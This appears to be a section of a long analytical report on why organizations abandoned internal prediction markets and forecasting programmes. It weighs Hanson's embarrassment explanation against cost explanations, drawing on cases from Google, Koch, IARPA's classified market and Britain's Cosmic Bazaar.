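Nuño Sempere, who co-wrote the Yagudin report, observes that firms readily adopt machine-learning forecasts of sales, supply chains and the weather. He takes this as evidence for high costs and poor performance over Hanson's explanation. Weather forecasts are consistent with Hanson's explanation, since they embarrass nobody, but sales forecasts are harder to reconcile with it. The report also lists commercial software that forecasts project schedules and staff turnover, both of which reflect on managers, so leaders evidently tolerate some accurate forecasts about their own work. They may mind a forecast less when it comes from software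 they control than when it is a market price that hundreds of employees can see, but then they would be objecting to publicity rather than accuracy.

### Kling's objection

In response to Hanson's essay on Econlib (2011), the economist Arnold Kling argued that if accurate forecasts help a business, a company that suppresses them should lose to one that doesn't. Competitive, profit-seeking firms have to care about results, he said, so Hanson must be assuming that competition has failed.

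In a passage that Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Seeking Firm Info Hypocrisy Examples*, Kling himself argues that decision-makers will resist experiments and prediction markets because using them means admitting ignorance, which lowers their status. The dispute is over whether companies whose leaders act on this motive can stay competitive. A reader of Hanson's blog argued that even if 99% of chief executives refuse to use prediction markets, the other 1% should gain a large advantage. Sempere adds that a company would struggle to keep a valuable method secret, because employees leave and take the knowledge with them.

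One answer is that shareholders have little power to correct bad management. In *Prediction Markets*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson says that board members usually own little of the company and have other goals, and that companies seem to be much better run when the people who control them own large stakes. Readers of his blog added that the law limits hostile takeovers, in which an investor buys a badly run company against its managers' wishes and replaces them.

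Easier takeovers probably wouldn't help much. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and better forecasts would add 1% to that, or $100 million. A buyer who has to pay 20% above the market price spends an extra $2 billion, so a takeover to improve forecasting would lose money unless the improvement were worth far more. The point about owners is more promising, because it implies that privately held companies should use prediction markets more. Koch Industries, which is privately held, has nearly five years of data from its prediction market. But that market covered events outside the company, so it may have lasted because of the private ownership or because the questions were harmless.

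Another answer is that every rival also has human managers. Hanson endorsed this reply in the comments on Econlib, saying that an arrangement can be inefficient for everyone even though no individual can do better by acting differently. Suppose ten managers, each with a 50% chance of meeting a deadline, are competing for funds. Nine say they are sure to meet it. The tenth publishes the market's 50% estimate, looks like the weakest candidate and loses the money, so honesty doesn't spread.

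This explains why an ordinary manager would not go first, but it explains less well why nobody else does. Another commenter on Kling's post objected that good managers should want their results measured, because the comparison will favour them. Owners who run their own companies don't need to impress a board. A few such managers or owners would be enough to start the competition that Kling describes, if accurate forecasting brought a large advantage.

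Rejecting accurate forecasts may not put a company at a noticeable disadvantage to its rivals. The prediction markets that Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) studied reduced the typical forecasting error by around 13% at best, and only some decisions depend on forecasts. Yagudin and colleagues mention a data scientist who put the gain from introducing "big data" at already competitive traditional companies at 1% to 2%. Suppose better forecasts raise a company's average annual profit from $100 million to $101 million, while its profits and those of an otherwise identical rival each vary by about $20 million from year to year. An observer would need around 3,000 years of results to be confident that the first company was better run. Competition can't quickly eliminate a weakness that small, and rivals would have trouble noticing anything to copy.

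If a market adds 1% to profits, a leader can reject it for selfish reasons without ruining the company, which answers Kling's objection. But a gain that small also weakens Hanson's case, because the leader could instead be rejecting the market to save staff time. One manager who commented on Kling's post was convinced by Hanson and tried betting markets, but dropped them because the improvement did not justify the management time. For valuable forecasts, such as oil prices, the manager found that a public market already existed.

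Another commenter, whose reply doesn't assume that competition has failed, asked whether slightly better forecasts matter more to a company than workers who are inspired by their leaders. The commenter cited a 2002 review by Dirks and Ferrin, in which trust in leaders had a correlation of 0.59 with commitment to the organization but only 0.17 with job performance (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). So inspiration may increase loyalty more than output, and the figures don't show that publishing forecasts would reduce trust. If publishing them did, companies that dropped their markets could have been right to do so.

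More recently, in the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still says that new ways of governing an organization threaten the people in charge, but he puts more weight than before on the problem that innovators usually capture only a small part of what their ideas are worth to the world. This problem, which applies equally to inventions that threaten nobody, helps explain why no vendor grew rich enough to perfect the product and force it on reluctant customers.

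Leaders may still reject forecasts that embarrass them even if Kling's objection is right, but the objection limits how much a competitive company can be losing by letting them do so. The available accuracy figures suggest that the losses were modest. Governments can lose much more, because no rival ministry takes over when one forecasts badly. Elections are a weak substitute for that competition. One of Hanson's readers argued that a capable politician with a documented record of failed forecasts would be less likely to win than one with no record, in which case voters would reward the politician who closed the prediction market.

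## The case that prediction markets were not worth their cost

A manager with nothing to fear from a forecast might still drop a prediction market because running it takes more effort than the answers are worth. Yagudin and colleagues make the fullest case for this explanation. They wrote their report for Upstart, an AI lending company, and advised against setting up an internal market except perhaps for narrow uses. Like Hanson, they have an interest in the question, because their group, Samotsvety, sells forecasts. Some of their points come from essays by the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and most rest on experience and argument rather than measurement.

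### Questions, hours and colleagues

To run a prediction market, a company needs questions that its employees know something about, that managers are unsure how to handle, and that someone can later settle without argument. Few questions meet all three conditions. An election attracts plenty of traders but seldom affects a company's plans. A decision to drop a product line matters much more, but perhaps only five people know enough to bet on it.

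Wording a question precisely is harder than it looks. Yagudin and colleagues give the example of which party will control the US Senate. The seat count may not settle this if the seats split evenly and the vice-president breaks ties, or if independents side with one party. Similarly, if a question asks whether a product will launch by 1 March, it is unclear whether releasing it to 200 test customers on 27 February counts. Traders who think a question was resolved unfairly tend to stop trading.

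A precise question can also measure the wrong thing. In *The death and life of prediction markets at Google*, a Hacker News discussion posted by mfro, one forecaster described a question that measured progress in language models by the best score on an old test, the Penn Treebank. Researchers moved on to newer tests and stopped reporting that score, so the question ended up measuring the test's popularity.

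Dan Schwarz, the engineer who started Google's second prediction market, calls question-writing a major bottleneck. He told Collier, in *Behind the scenes*, that most bad questions are too trivial, because after half an hour of research there is little more to learn and all good forecasters give about the same answer. On a good question, further research keeps changing a forecaster's mind.

Trading also takes up employees' time. If 20 employees who earn $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, the company pays $1,000 to $40,000 for their time. For Google's first market, Yagudin and colleagues put the implied wage bill at between $50,000 and $15m, with a best guess of $1.5m, or about $5,600 for each of the 270 questions in the published data. The top of that range is 300 times the bottom, which is too wide to tell whether the market paid for itself. Google also let staff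 use some working hours for their own projects, and the real cost was small if the hours spent trading would otherwise have produced little.

Google could have afforded even $15m without much difficulty. The greater burden is on the staff who have to find time to review questions and persuade colleagues to take part, often on top of another job. Traders also have to follow the market at inconvenient times, because those who react quickly to news profit at the expense of those who check in every other week. Lifland, one of the report's authors, found himself spending more time on forecasting sites than seemed sensible.

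A prediction market might save money by replacing some meetings, which are also expensive, but at first a company would have to run both. For questions that need no inside knowledge, the company could instead use a public forecasting site such as Metaculus, which in 2021 could run a tournament or a batch of questions for roughly $1,000 to $5,000.

The benefits of prediction markets were harder to notice than the costs, because an organization whose decisions improved somewhat would still make plenty of bad ones. This also hurt vendors, who could charge only for improvements their customers could see. That revenue may not have been enough to pay for good software. The software was often clumsy, which put off traders who might have made the forecasts more valuable.

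Betting may also divide colleagues. When employees trade with each other, one person's profit is another's loss, and people start to hope their bets pay off. Once a team has debated a plan and settled on it, its manager won't want a third of the members holding contracts that pay out if the plan fails. Other employees may see the prizes as a bonus for people who are good with numbers. Yagudin and colleagues don't measure such damage, however, and one commenter in the Hacker News discussion recalled that most people at Google used its market casually. A company can also have employees trade against an automated market maker instead of each other, so that the company pays the winnings, although a leaderboard would still show who did badly.

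Another participant noticed a problem with Google's most successful forecast, which led executives to change how they hired for a senior job. Traders who had bet that the company would miss its target lost because the executives read the price and acted on it. If this happened often, well-informed people would stop betting on anything executives could change. The company could refund bets when it changes a plan, but traders would then have done the research without reward.

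### When an accurate forecast is worth nothing

Yagudin and colleagues suspect that many forecasts, including those of late projects, would have changed no decisions however accurate they were.

A hypothetical company will lose $10m if it misses a launch date. For $2m it can hire extra engineers, who would raise the chance of meeting the date by 30 percentage points. That reduces the expected loss by $3m, so hiring them leaves the company $1m better off on average.

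The company now opens a prediction market, and the price could settle at either 15% or 50%. The engineers would raise the chance by 30 points in either case, from 15% to 45% or from 50% to 80%. They are worth $3m at either price, so the company hires them, as it would have done without a market. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast could be worth nothing, and the company has still paid for the traders' time.

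The forecast becomes valuable if it might show that the extra engineers aren't needed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the price will settle at 90%, where extra engineers could add at most 10 points, worth $1m. By not adding them, the company would save the $2m it had planned to spend and give up at most $1m of benefit, for a net gain of at least $1m. A 20% chance of that gain is worth at least $200,000, five times the highest cost per question in the estimate above.

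The example covers only one decision, but the forecast is worthless only if it changes none of the company's decisions. A company that wouldn't change its hiring because of a 15% forecast might still use it to warn customers.

Hanson accepts part of this criticism. In notes of a 2014 conversation published by Open Philanthropy, he says that decision-makers don't always know how to act on the forecasts they get, and that conditional forecasts would be more obviously useful. To get conditional forecasts, the company would run one market on its chance of meeting the date with extra engineers and another on its chance without them. The gap between the prices would show how much traders expected the engineers to help. The company would have to cancel every bet in the market for the option it rejected, which gives people less reason to trade.

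The cost explanation is also hard to separate from Hanson's. A leader who has announced a date may refuse to reconsider it, whatever the forecast. The records would then make the forecast look useless, even though it was ignored for the reason Hanson gives. So evidence that nobody acted on a market supports the cost explanation only if the leaders were willing to change course.

### When the price is inside information

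Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, thought the company's first prediction market was hard to use because the events Google most wanted probabilities for were too sensitive to cover safely. When Cowen (2019) asked him in *Hal Varian on Taking the Academic Approach to Business (Ep. 69)* why more businesses don't use prediction markets, Varian said a market on those events might break the US securities regulator's rules on inside information.

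Suppose 12 people know that a company is negotiating to buy a rival, and the company asks 1,000 employees to bet on whether the purchase will happen. If the price jumps from 20% to 80%, all 1,000 learn that the deal will probably go through. Any of them could profit by buying the rival's shares, but would risk prosecution for it. The company could restrict the market to the 12 people who already know, but they could share what they know in a meeting instead.

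Cowen objected that corporate prediction markets are also rare in countries where insider trading has been legal or the authorities haven't enforced the law against it. Varian replied that he was speaking only about Google. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the law can't be the general explanation. The law also doesn't easily explain why Koch Industries limited its market to outside events, since the company is privately held and has no listed shares for its staff to trade on inside news.

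Varian also pointed out that a company gains nothing by copying a market that already exists. He mentioned a Ford market on the price of gasoline, which mattered to the company, revealed none of its secrets and went beyond what the futures market covered. Companies may not have many such questions.

The growth of public prediction markets has made the danger of leaks more obvious, since an internal market on launch dates would give every employee who can see it information to use in outside bets. The Information reported that four accounts on Polymarket, a large betting site, made over $13,000 in December 2025 by correctly betting that OpenAI would release a new model by a certain date. The bets raised suspicions of inside knowledge, and companies have been extending their share-trading rules to cover such bets. In 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for trading on prediction markets, according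 to Asterisk (2026). PhoneArena (2026) reported the arrest of a Google engineer accused of using the company's internal data to make $1.2m on Polymarket.

### Google's two markets

Google employees started the company's first prediction market, Prophit, as an experiment in 2005. IFTF's *Google aggregates knowledge internally as well* quotes Google's announcement that over a thousand staff had bid on 146 events, including product launches and office openings. The organizers also included "fun markets", as The Dartmouth (2008) called them, on subjects such as film ratings and sports, which helped attract traders.

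Accounts differ on when Google's prediction market ended. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) dates the market to 2005–2007, which matches the published trading data. A summary of Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* says the project ended in 2011 and that legal and political problems with online gambling had blocked a public version. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that the market wound down because its founders left and nobody really knew what to do with it.

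That sounds more like indifference than hostility. The best-known embarrassment, over the unfilled senior job, ended with an executive making a joke and changing the plan, and no manager in these accounts tried to shut the market down. But a manager who disliked a volunteer-run market could have let it end by not replacing the volunteers after they left.

Schwarz and a small group of colleagues started a new market, Gleangen, in 2020, when the pandemic had made planning difficult. Anyone at Google could propose a question, and moderators rewrote the many that were too vague. Traders could indicate that the current forecast was too high or too low, or enter a range of their own. They used play money, and some won prizes such as iPads. By December 2021, after about a year of operation, over 10,000 employees had made more than 175,000 predictions. About seven times as many people had taken part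 as in the first market.

Executives don't seem to have used the market much. Employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten saw no evidence that company leaders paid much attention to the forecasts when making decisions. The most popular use was by staff who wanted to know when they would have to return to the office. This was the impression of a few unnamed people early in the market's life, but Schwarz's own account is similar.

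In passages quoted in the Hacker News discussion, Schwarz concludes that he and his colleagues asked the wrong questions. They asked whether Google would build large language models into Gmail by spring 2023, but executives would rather have known whether Microsoft would build them into Outlook. He adds that using forecasts of a company's own progress means solving "complex operational problems" and understanding "the moral mazes that managers face", and that forecasts about competitors avoid nearly all of this. The first difficulty concerns usefulness, and the second is close to Hanson's view. Executives may have wanted forecasts about Microsoft because they knew less about it, or because nobody at Google would be blamed for what Microsoft did.

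The second market is still running, it seems, although its founder, Schwarz, left Google in 2022. As of August 2024 the team was still trying to make it useful to senior management. In the 2026 Asterisk article, Schwarz calls it Google's "current" internal prediction market, but this is a passing remark by a former employee. If it is right, the market has run for about six years. There is still little evidence that its forecasts reach the people who make decisions, so for now Google seems to be keeping the market without using it.

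### The forecasts that firms do buy

Companies that gave up on prediction markets have kept buying other forecasts. People.ai, a sales-forecasting start-up, raised $100m at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Sempere argues that such purchases suggest companies dropped the markets because of cost rather than fear. The argument has some force, because once a machine-learning model can forecast weekly sales, each extra forecast costs very little, whereas a market needs more of its traders' time for every new question.

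One reply is that the software takes over a job somebody used to do by hand, so no executive has to put a prediction on record that might later look foolish. The company presumably doesn't show the results to the whole workforce, either. And the software forecasts routine things, such as next quarter's sales, but doesn't estimate how the chief executive's new strategy would affect sales.

This reply only partly works, because executives don't have to make predictions in a prediction market either. The market embarrasses them when its forecast contradicts a date or target they have already announced, and scheduling software can do the same. The main remaining difference is how many people see the forecast, so the success of forecasting software is only weak evidence that leaders would accept an accurate forecast in front of their staff. It would be stronger evidence if companies bought tools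 that rated named executives' proposals and showed everyone the ratings.

### Applying Hanson's test

The table applies the test from Hanson's 2007 slides to nine corporate markets. "Threat" means Hanson's explanation, and "cost" means the view that the market wasn't worth the effort.

| Market | What it forecast | Who might look bad | Sponsor | How it ended | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
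| Siemens, 1990s | A software deadline | Project managers | An experiment | Not recorded | Unclear |
| Hewlett-Packard, 1996–1999 | Mostly product sales | Staff behind the official forecast | The company, with Caltech academics | Apparently stopped when the collaboration did | Both fit |
| Microsoft, 2000s | Project schedules and other topics | Managers who set the dates | In-house researchers | Little interest in schedule markets; end not recorded | Both fit, threat slightly better |
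| Google, first market | Launches, office openings, demand | Project teams and executives | Employee volunteers | Wound down after the founders left | Both fit, cost slightly better |
| Koch Industries, 2008–2013 | Commodity prices, unemployment, elections | Almost nobody inside | The company | Ran for at least five years or nearly so | Threat, weakly |
| Ford, 2010 | Weekly sales, new features | Official forecasters and designers | The company | Not recorded | Unclear |
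| Video game company | Review scores of its own games | Marketing staff and executives | Crowdcast, a vendor | Executives were delighted; end not recorded | Counts against threat |
| Consumer goods company | Sales, new customers, oil prices | Head of sales | Crowdcast | Vendor lost the contract | Threat, on the vendor's account |
| Google, second market | Covid-19, engineering milestones, technology trends | Some project teams | Schwarz and colleagues | Apparently still running, with little sign of use | Both fit |

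These judgements are rough, and another reader could reasonably change several of them. They don't clearly favour either explanation. The two cases that seem to support Hanson most are Koch, where a harmless market lasted, and the consumer goods company, where the head of sales ignored accurate forecasts. But Koch's market was also small and may have lasted because it was cheap, and the account of the consumer goods company comes from a vendor explaining why it lost a customer.

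Both explanations predict that a market will close when its champion leaves, as at Google, or when its outside partner leaves, as at Hewlett-Packard. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know whether anyone offered to take over, who turned them down, and whether the market had recently embarrassed that person. None of the published accounts includes this information.

The sample is also small and unrepresentative. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland name 27 organizations that have used prediction markets, and most left no public account of how the experiment ended. They add that academics who study a market and then move on to other subjects rarely write up why. The three also disagree on how much to infer from the closures. Sempere thinks companies would have kept the markets if they were as good as advertised. Yagudin thinks many good management techniques go unused, and objects to company-wide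 markets mainly because they might damage relations among staff. Lifland isn't sure whether the markets cost more than they were worth or whether managers neglected them because they undermined the managers' own value.

Schwarz writes in Asterisk that Metaculus has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts on health, technology and global risks over more than ten years, with very little effect on institutions. An organization could read these public forecasts without asking its staff to trade or exposing any of its own managers. If fear of embarrassment were the main obstacle, the forecasts should have found many more users than markets on companies' own deadlines did. Schwarz was once Metaculus's chief technology officer and now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has reasons to think older methods fell short. Still, his observation is a problem for Hanson's view, because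 it suggests that many organizations don't know what to do with a probability even when it threatens nobody.

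## Why governments closed accurate forecasting programmes

Most questions in government forecasting programmes are about foreign events, so these programmes provide a second test of why accurate tools get dropped. A correct forecast that a ceasefire abroad will collapse doesn't usually show that a minister broke a promise, but it may show that the government's own analysts were wrong. If fear of embarrassment is the main obstacle, we would expect most of the resistance to come from the analysts. The American programmes also left better evidence than any company's did, because researchers later asked people familiar with the programmes why they never caught on.

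### The classified market

In 2010 the US Director of National Intelligence's office and IARPA, an agency that funds research for the intelligence services, opened a prediction market on the services' classified network. Analysts traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. The market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022). One person interviewed for the paper estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market.

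The market seems to have been more accurate than written intelligence reports, though the evidence is weaker than it first looks. Researchers turned 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports into questions and posted them on the market. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. A 70% forecast of an event that happened counted as an error of 30 points. The average error was 30 points for the market and 42 for the reports.

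The market had the advantage of later news, but this doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the reports still missed by 39 points when the readers allowed for events since publication. A critic who reanalysed the data found a more serious problem. The readers had made their own forecasts before opening each report, and what they took the report to imply was closely related to those forecasts, which were about as accurate as the market's. So the test may have measured the readers as much as the reports, and an agency might have done nearly as well as the market by asking an experienced analyst for a numerical forecast.

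The same data show that written reports are hard to prove wrong. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their interpretations of the same report differed by 50 points or more. Hanson's theory that people want room to fudge would predict such vague wording, although analysts may also write this way out of habit.

The market needed a permanent office to keep it running. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments on behalf of all the intelligence agencies, took on the job and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that a research agency should not operate a finished system, and the funding ran out in 2020.

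### The contest that Tetlock and Mellers won

Between 2010 and 2015 IARPA also ran a contest in which research teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts from prediction polls. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained volunteers to avoid common biases and to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before). It grouped forecasters into teams and gave more weight to those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters.

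An algorithm then made the average forecast more extreme. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* gives the example of raising an average of 80% to 95% and lowering one of 30% to 15%. The reasoning is that each forecaster is cautious because they have seen only part of the evidence, so a group that pooled everything it knew would be more confident than its average member. Squaring the odds has roughly this effect. It turns odds of 4 to 1 (80%) into 16 to 1 (94%), and odds of 3 to 7 (30%) into 9 to 49 (about 16%). But perhaps nobody in the group believes the final number, so a policymaker who wants to know the reasons for it has no obvious person to ask.

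The contest covered 500 questions and over a million forecasts. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports the winning team's claim that its best forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the four other teams. They also beat the classified market by about 34%. This last figure led to a popular story that amateurs with an internet connection had outperformed professionals with access to classified information.

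*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* attributes part of the accuracy gap between the project's forecasters and the market to the project's algorithm, which combined forecasts better than a market did. According to *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, a like-for-like test was impossible because the superforecasters had no prediction market that year. The comparison was instead between the market and all the project's poll forecasters, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the people and how much from the method.

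Tetlock has suggested that forecasting tournaments disappeared from the US intelligence agencies because they exposed the inaccuracy of experienced professionals, according to Arc Digital. He knew the programmes well, but he also led the team that exposed the inaccuracy. The timing does little to support his explanation. The contest was a time-limited research project, and the classified market ran for about five years after the contest ended. IARPA also kept paying for better forecasts. In May 2020 it completed another programme, which combined human and machine forecasts and improved accuracy by 10% over its baseline. But no other office took over the job of getting analysts to use the forecasts.

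### Twenty-five interviews

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022. All of them had used or knew about the market or the contest's work. They ranged from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor, and half had spent at least 12 years in government. Each interview lasted 30 minutes, and the interviewees were anonymous.

The researchers started with five hypotheses from earlier scholarship on technology, risk and bureaucracy. Their key question was how to get new forecasting programmes past the research stage and make them permanent. They judged which hypotheses each person's answers supported, and also counted relevant remarks in reply to other questions.

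An answer counted towards a hypothesis if even one of the three researchers thought it was related. In a note to the article, they say they also debated their disagreements until they were unanimous, which sounds like a stricter rule. The average interviewee counted towards 1.8 hypotheses, so the shares in the table add up to 180%.

| Hypothesis | People | Share | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
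| Bureaucratic politics: analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts | 15 | 60% | No agency had the job of introducing such tools |
| Lack of interest: numerical probabilities didn't help decision-makers | 14 | 56% | Most big choices don't depend on whether a chance is 20% or 40% |
| Perceived efficacy: people didn't know the forecasts were accurate | 12 | 48% | An analyst took the traders for bored colleagues without real jobs |
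| Ease of use: the platforms were awkward | 2 | 8% | A phone app would have helped |
| Lack of transparency: people distrusted methods they couldn't follow | 2 | 8% | Listeners discount a method they only hear described |

The gap between the top three reasons and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance, but the order of the top three means little. With so few interviews, a difference like the one between 60% and 48% would appear about half the time even if the two reasons were equally common.

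The interviewees who cited a lack of interest gave answers similar to the argument that a forecast is worthless if it changes no decision. One said that forecasting tools were designed to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". Another said the forecasts were among the many things that policymakers mean to read but rarely do.

The claim about 20% and 40% is doubtful as a general rule. If protecting an embassy costs $30m and would prevent a $100m loss in an attack, the protection is worth buying when the chance of an attack is above 30%, so a forecast of 40% instead of 20% would change the decision. Samotin and colleagues also cite experiments in which precise probabilities influenced national security professionals. Perhaps few of the market's questions produced forecasts near the probability at which a decision would change.

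Most of those who cited lack of interest thought a senior champion could overcome it. One wanted an important reader of intelligence to demand the crowd's forecast, and another recommended a champion who controls funding. Samotin and colleagues conclude that policymakers' lack of interest was the most fundamental problem, because a champion would also give analysts a reason to use the tool. That is plausible, but a champion can leave, as Google's did.

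Only two people mentioned ease of use, which is some evidence against the view that cheaper and more convenient forecasts will be enough. But the researchers note that people might have complained more about the software if more of them had used it.

### No owner, or fear of being scored

"Bureaucratic politics" combines two complaints with different implications. Some interviewees said nobody was responsible for the tools, and others said analysts and their managers feared them. We can't tell from a count of 15 which problem was more common.

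Of the nine people whose views the article describes under this heading, four talked about a lack of clear responsibility. Two said that no agency was responsible for introducing analytic tools across the intelligence community. Another said that nobody takes responsibility for a job that everyone shares, and the fourth said that only legally required work gets done. A fifth person complained that analysts work in silos that discourage new techniques.

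Two people described a fear of being judged. One speculated that middle-ranking officials would dislike forecasts that could "create a system of accountability" by recording when the officials were wrong. The other said analysts feared being second-guessed, and that it took a disaster as large as 9/11 to make people look for other sources. Two others said middle managers were averse to risk, which may or may not refer to the same fear. One of the people who mentioned ownership also said the market challenged the hierarchy because it gave analysts' views equal weight whatever their rank.

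Between two and five of the nine gave an answer that fits Hanson's explanation, depending on how broadly one reads it. The article doesn't describe the other six answers in the category, so the number could be higher.

Missing ownership doesn't fit neatly into either explanation. Suppose a prediction market costs $3m a year to run and is worth $1m a year to each of ten agencies. The government as a whole would gain $7m a year by keeping it, but any agency that paid for it alone would lose $2m. Each agency gets 10% of the benefit, so s is 10% in its leader's calculation. Every agency head could refuse to pay for the market even if they believed in it and had nothing to fear from it.

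An office might also decline to own a tool that it sees as a threat. The National Intelligence Council writes the kind of assessments the market competed with, so it may have had this motive for handing the market back. This reason does not appear in any of the published answers. Eight interviewees still thought the council would be a good place for a future programme, and ten preferred the office of the Director of National Intelligence.

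The interviews may also have left out analysts who felt threatened by forecasting, because the researchers found people mainly through earlier forecasting projects and academic contacts. Supporters of forecasting might be expected to blame their opponents' fears, so it is somewhat telling that so few of the quoted answers did. But the key question was how to make future programmes last, and even someone who believes fear ended the last one might answer by recommending an office and a sponsor. The answers are also opinions about causes, and they don't show what the people who controlled the budget were thinking in 2020.

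### The market that never opened

An earlier American programme ended for a different reason, public outcry. In 2003 the Pentagon was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, a futures market meant to help predict terrorist attacks and other events. Senator Ron Wyden called it "grotesque", and the Pentagon dropped it within about a day of the outcry (summarized at the time by OODA Loop). Hanson, who had worked on the project, defended it by arguing that intelligence services already pay people to tell them about bad things.

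The Policy Analysis Market never produced a forecast, so it can't have closed because its forecasts were embarrassingly accurate or because they were useless. The Pentagon's leaders feared the reaction to having such a market at all. The leader's calculation includes outside pressure only as P, a penalty for dropping a tool. Here the public penalized leaders for keeping one, and that penalty belongs under c. Outside pressure can therefore lead an organization to close an accurate tool as well as to keep one.

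The classified market avoided much of this risk because its traders used points and the public couldn't see it. But secrecy also meant that few outsiders could object when it closed.

### Cosmic Bazaar

Britain launched its own forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. In its first year, about 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made over 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Around 200 took part each month. Forecasters could use only public information, and the site ranked them by accuracy. Arc Digital reports that they forecast anonymously, which should have reduced the fear of looking foolish in front of a superior.

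The tournament was still growing in early 2023. INFER (2023), a crowd-forecasting programme that supported the US government, announced that it would put the same science and technology questions to its own forecasters and to Cosmic Bazaar's. Cosmic Bazaar had 2,000 forecasters by then. INFER has since become the RAND Forecasting Initiative, so the US government kept some crowd forecasting after the classified market ended. The surviving programme draws on people both inside and outside the intelligence agencies, and their scores are less informative about the agencies' own analysts.

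Cosmic Bazaar, the UK government's internal forecasting market, closed at some point between early 2023 and 2026, but the government doesn't appear to have announced an exact date or a reason. INFER lists the joint questions as closing on 1 January 2024. That August the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a company to supply and manage an off-the-shelf platform for crowd forecasts on "high priority questions". A former Treasury official wrote in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* (2026) that the UK had closed the market.

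The 2024 advertisement didn't mention Cosmic Bazaar, so it's unclear whether officials were replacing software that still worked, looking for a way to restart a closed programme, or planning something separate. It was also only an early approach to suppliers, which doesn't commit a department to buying anything. Still, it suggests that some officials wanted scored, numerical forecasts, which is weak evidence against the idea that the Cabinet Office found them threatening.

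### Probabilities that don't reach ministers

The former Treasury official led the department's team on the economic response to the war in Ukraine and now runs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, which trains and advises organizations. In the official's experience, a paper that gives a percentage will probably not reach a cabinet minister, because the minister's private office or a senior official is likely to send it back as too technical. If it does reach the minister, he or she may not know what to do with the number. The official recalls working with ministers who could not read a graph properly.

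This is one practitioner's description of what usually happens, and it names no specific case. If it is right, the filter removes probabilities whether or not they are embarrassing, which supports the cost explanation more than Hanson's. If officials were using "too technical" as a polite excuse to block unwelcome numbers, welcome numbers should still get through, and the essay doesn't suggest that they do.

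Other parts of *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers* are closer to Hanson's view. The essay argues that people in policy meetings use words like "perhaps" and "likely" to hide their views, and that numbers are useful mainly because they reveal when two people in the same room are 40 points apart. People who prefer to hide their views presumably won't welcome that. A reader of the LessWrong version, who spent over a decade as an analyst at a small firm, added that some clients commission a large, expensive forecast mostly to justify a conclusion they have already reached. In this reader's experience, the better clients ignored the headline number and questioned the forecaster about the assumptions.

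The official also describes a more ordinary obstacle, a lack of money. The Bank of England and the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials were interested in forecasting workshops, but the official couldn't find the money to run them or to keep going for the six months the buyers' procurement would have taken. Meanwhile, donors were spending tens of millions of dollars on forecasting platforms and on reports that, the official says, practically no decision-maker reads.

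### The 2026 dispute over funding

The former top-ranked Manifold forecaster who called forecasting overrated made a similar complaint in 2026, but wanted the funding to stop. The forecaster estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement, who try to do the most good with their money, had spent close to $100m on forecasting, and argued that this should have produced results anyone can point to, as campaigns against malaria and battery cages have. Instead, the forecaster wrote, forecasting had become part of the movement's culture, a game that feels productive because the players get to be right when others are wrong.

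The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded and which received a large part of the money, replied that most of the benefits were confidential. The institute says it has advised senior US national security officials and influenced AI companies' policies on the safeguards that more capable models need. It could speak more openly about one of its tournaments, in which forecasters expected AI systems to reach top scores on most existing tests within a few years. That forecast helped prompt the grant-maker Coefficient Giving to offer funding for better tests, and its public announcement cited the tournament. The chief executive also conceded that the impact of forecasting research had so far fallen well short of their hopes.

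Critics were not satisfied. The essay's author warned that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it. Another reader objected that influencing a decision doesn't prove the decision improved. This objection is fair, and secrecy makes it hard to answer. The institute may well have useful results that it can't publish, but an institute with no useful results could say the same thing. The chief executive thought think tanks were a better comparison than malaria charities, because the benefits of think tanks, like those of the institute, are spread out and difficult to measure. That makes the lack of proof less surprising, but it doesn't show that the institute improves decisions.

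The dispute is relevant to government because these donors are unusually keen on forecasting. The former Treasury official says that even organizations in the movement struggle to use it in their own decisions. Fear might be part of the reason, since a forecast of a grant's outcome also reflects on the person who approved it. But a reader of the official's essay says the movement's Animal Welfare Fund does forecast the outcomes of its grants, so at least one funder has accepted this scrutiny.

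One participant in the funding dispute asked whose job it was to find the questions that better forecasts would help to answer. If leaders had looked and found none, forecasting might be of little use to them. If nobody had looked, the movement might have the same problem as the intelligence agencies, with plenty of people willing to make forecasts but nobody responsible for connecting those forecasts to decisions.

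## How people in organizations treat bad news

Records of closed markets and programmes rarely show what leaders thought of the findings. Hanson's explanation assumes that people in organizations dislike bad news enough to act on that dislike, and psychologists and economists have tested parts of this assumption directly. A warning can fail because a subordinate withholds it, the recipient turns on the messenger, or a leader avoids hearing it. The evidence is strongest for subordinates keeping quiet, but most of it comes from students dealing with friends or strangers, not employees dealing with a boss.

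### Keeping bad news back

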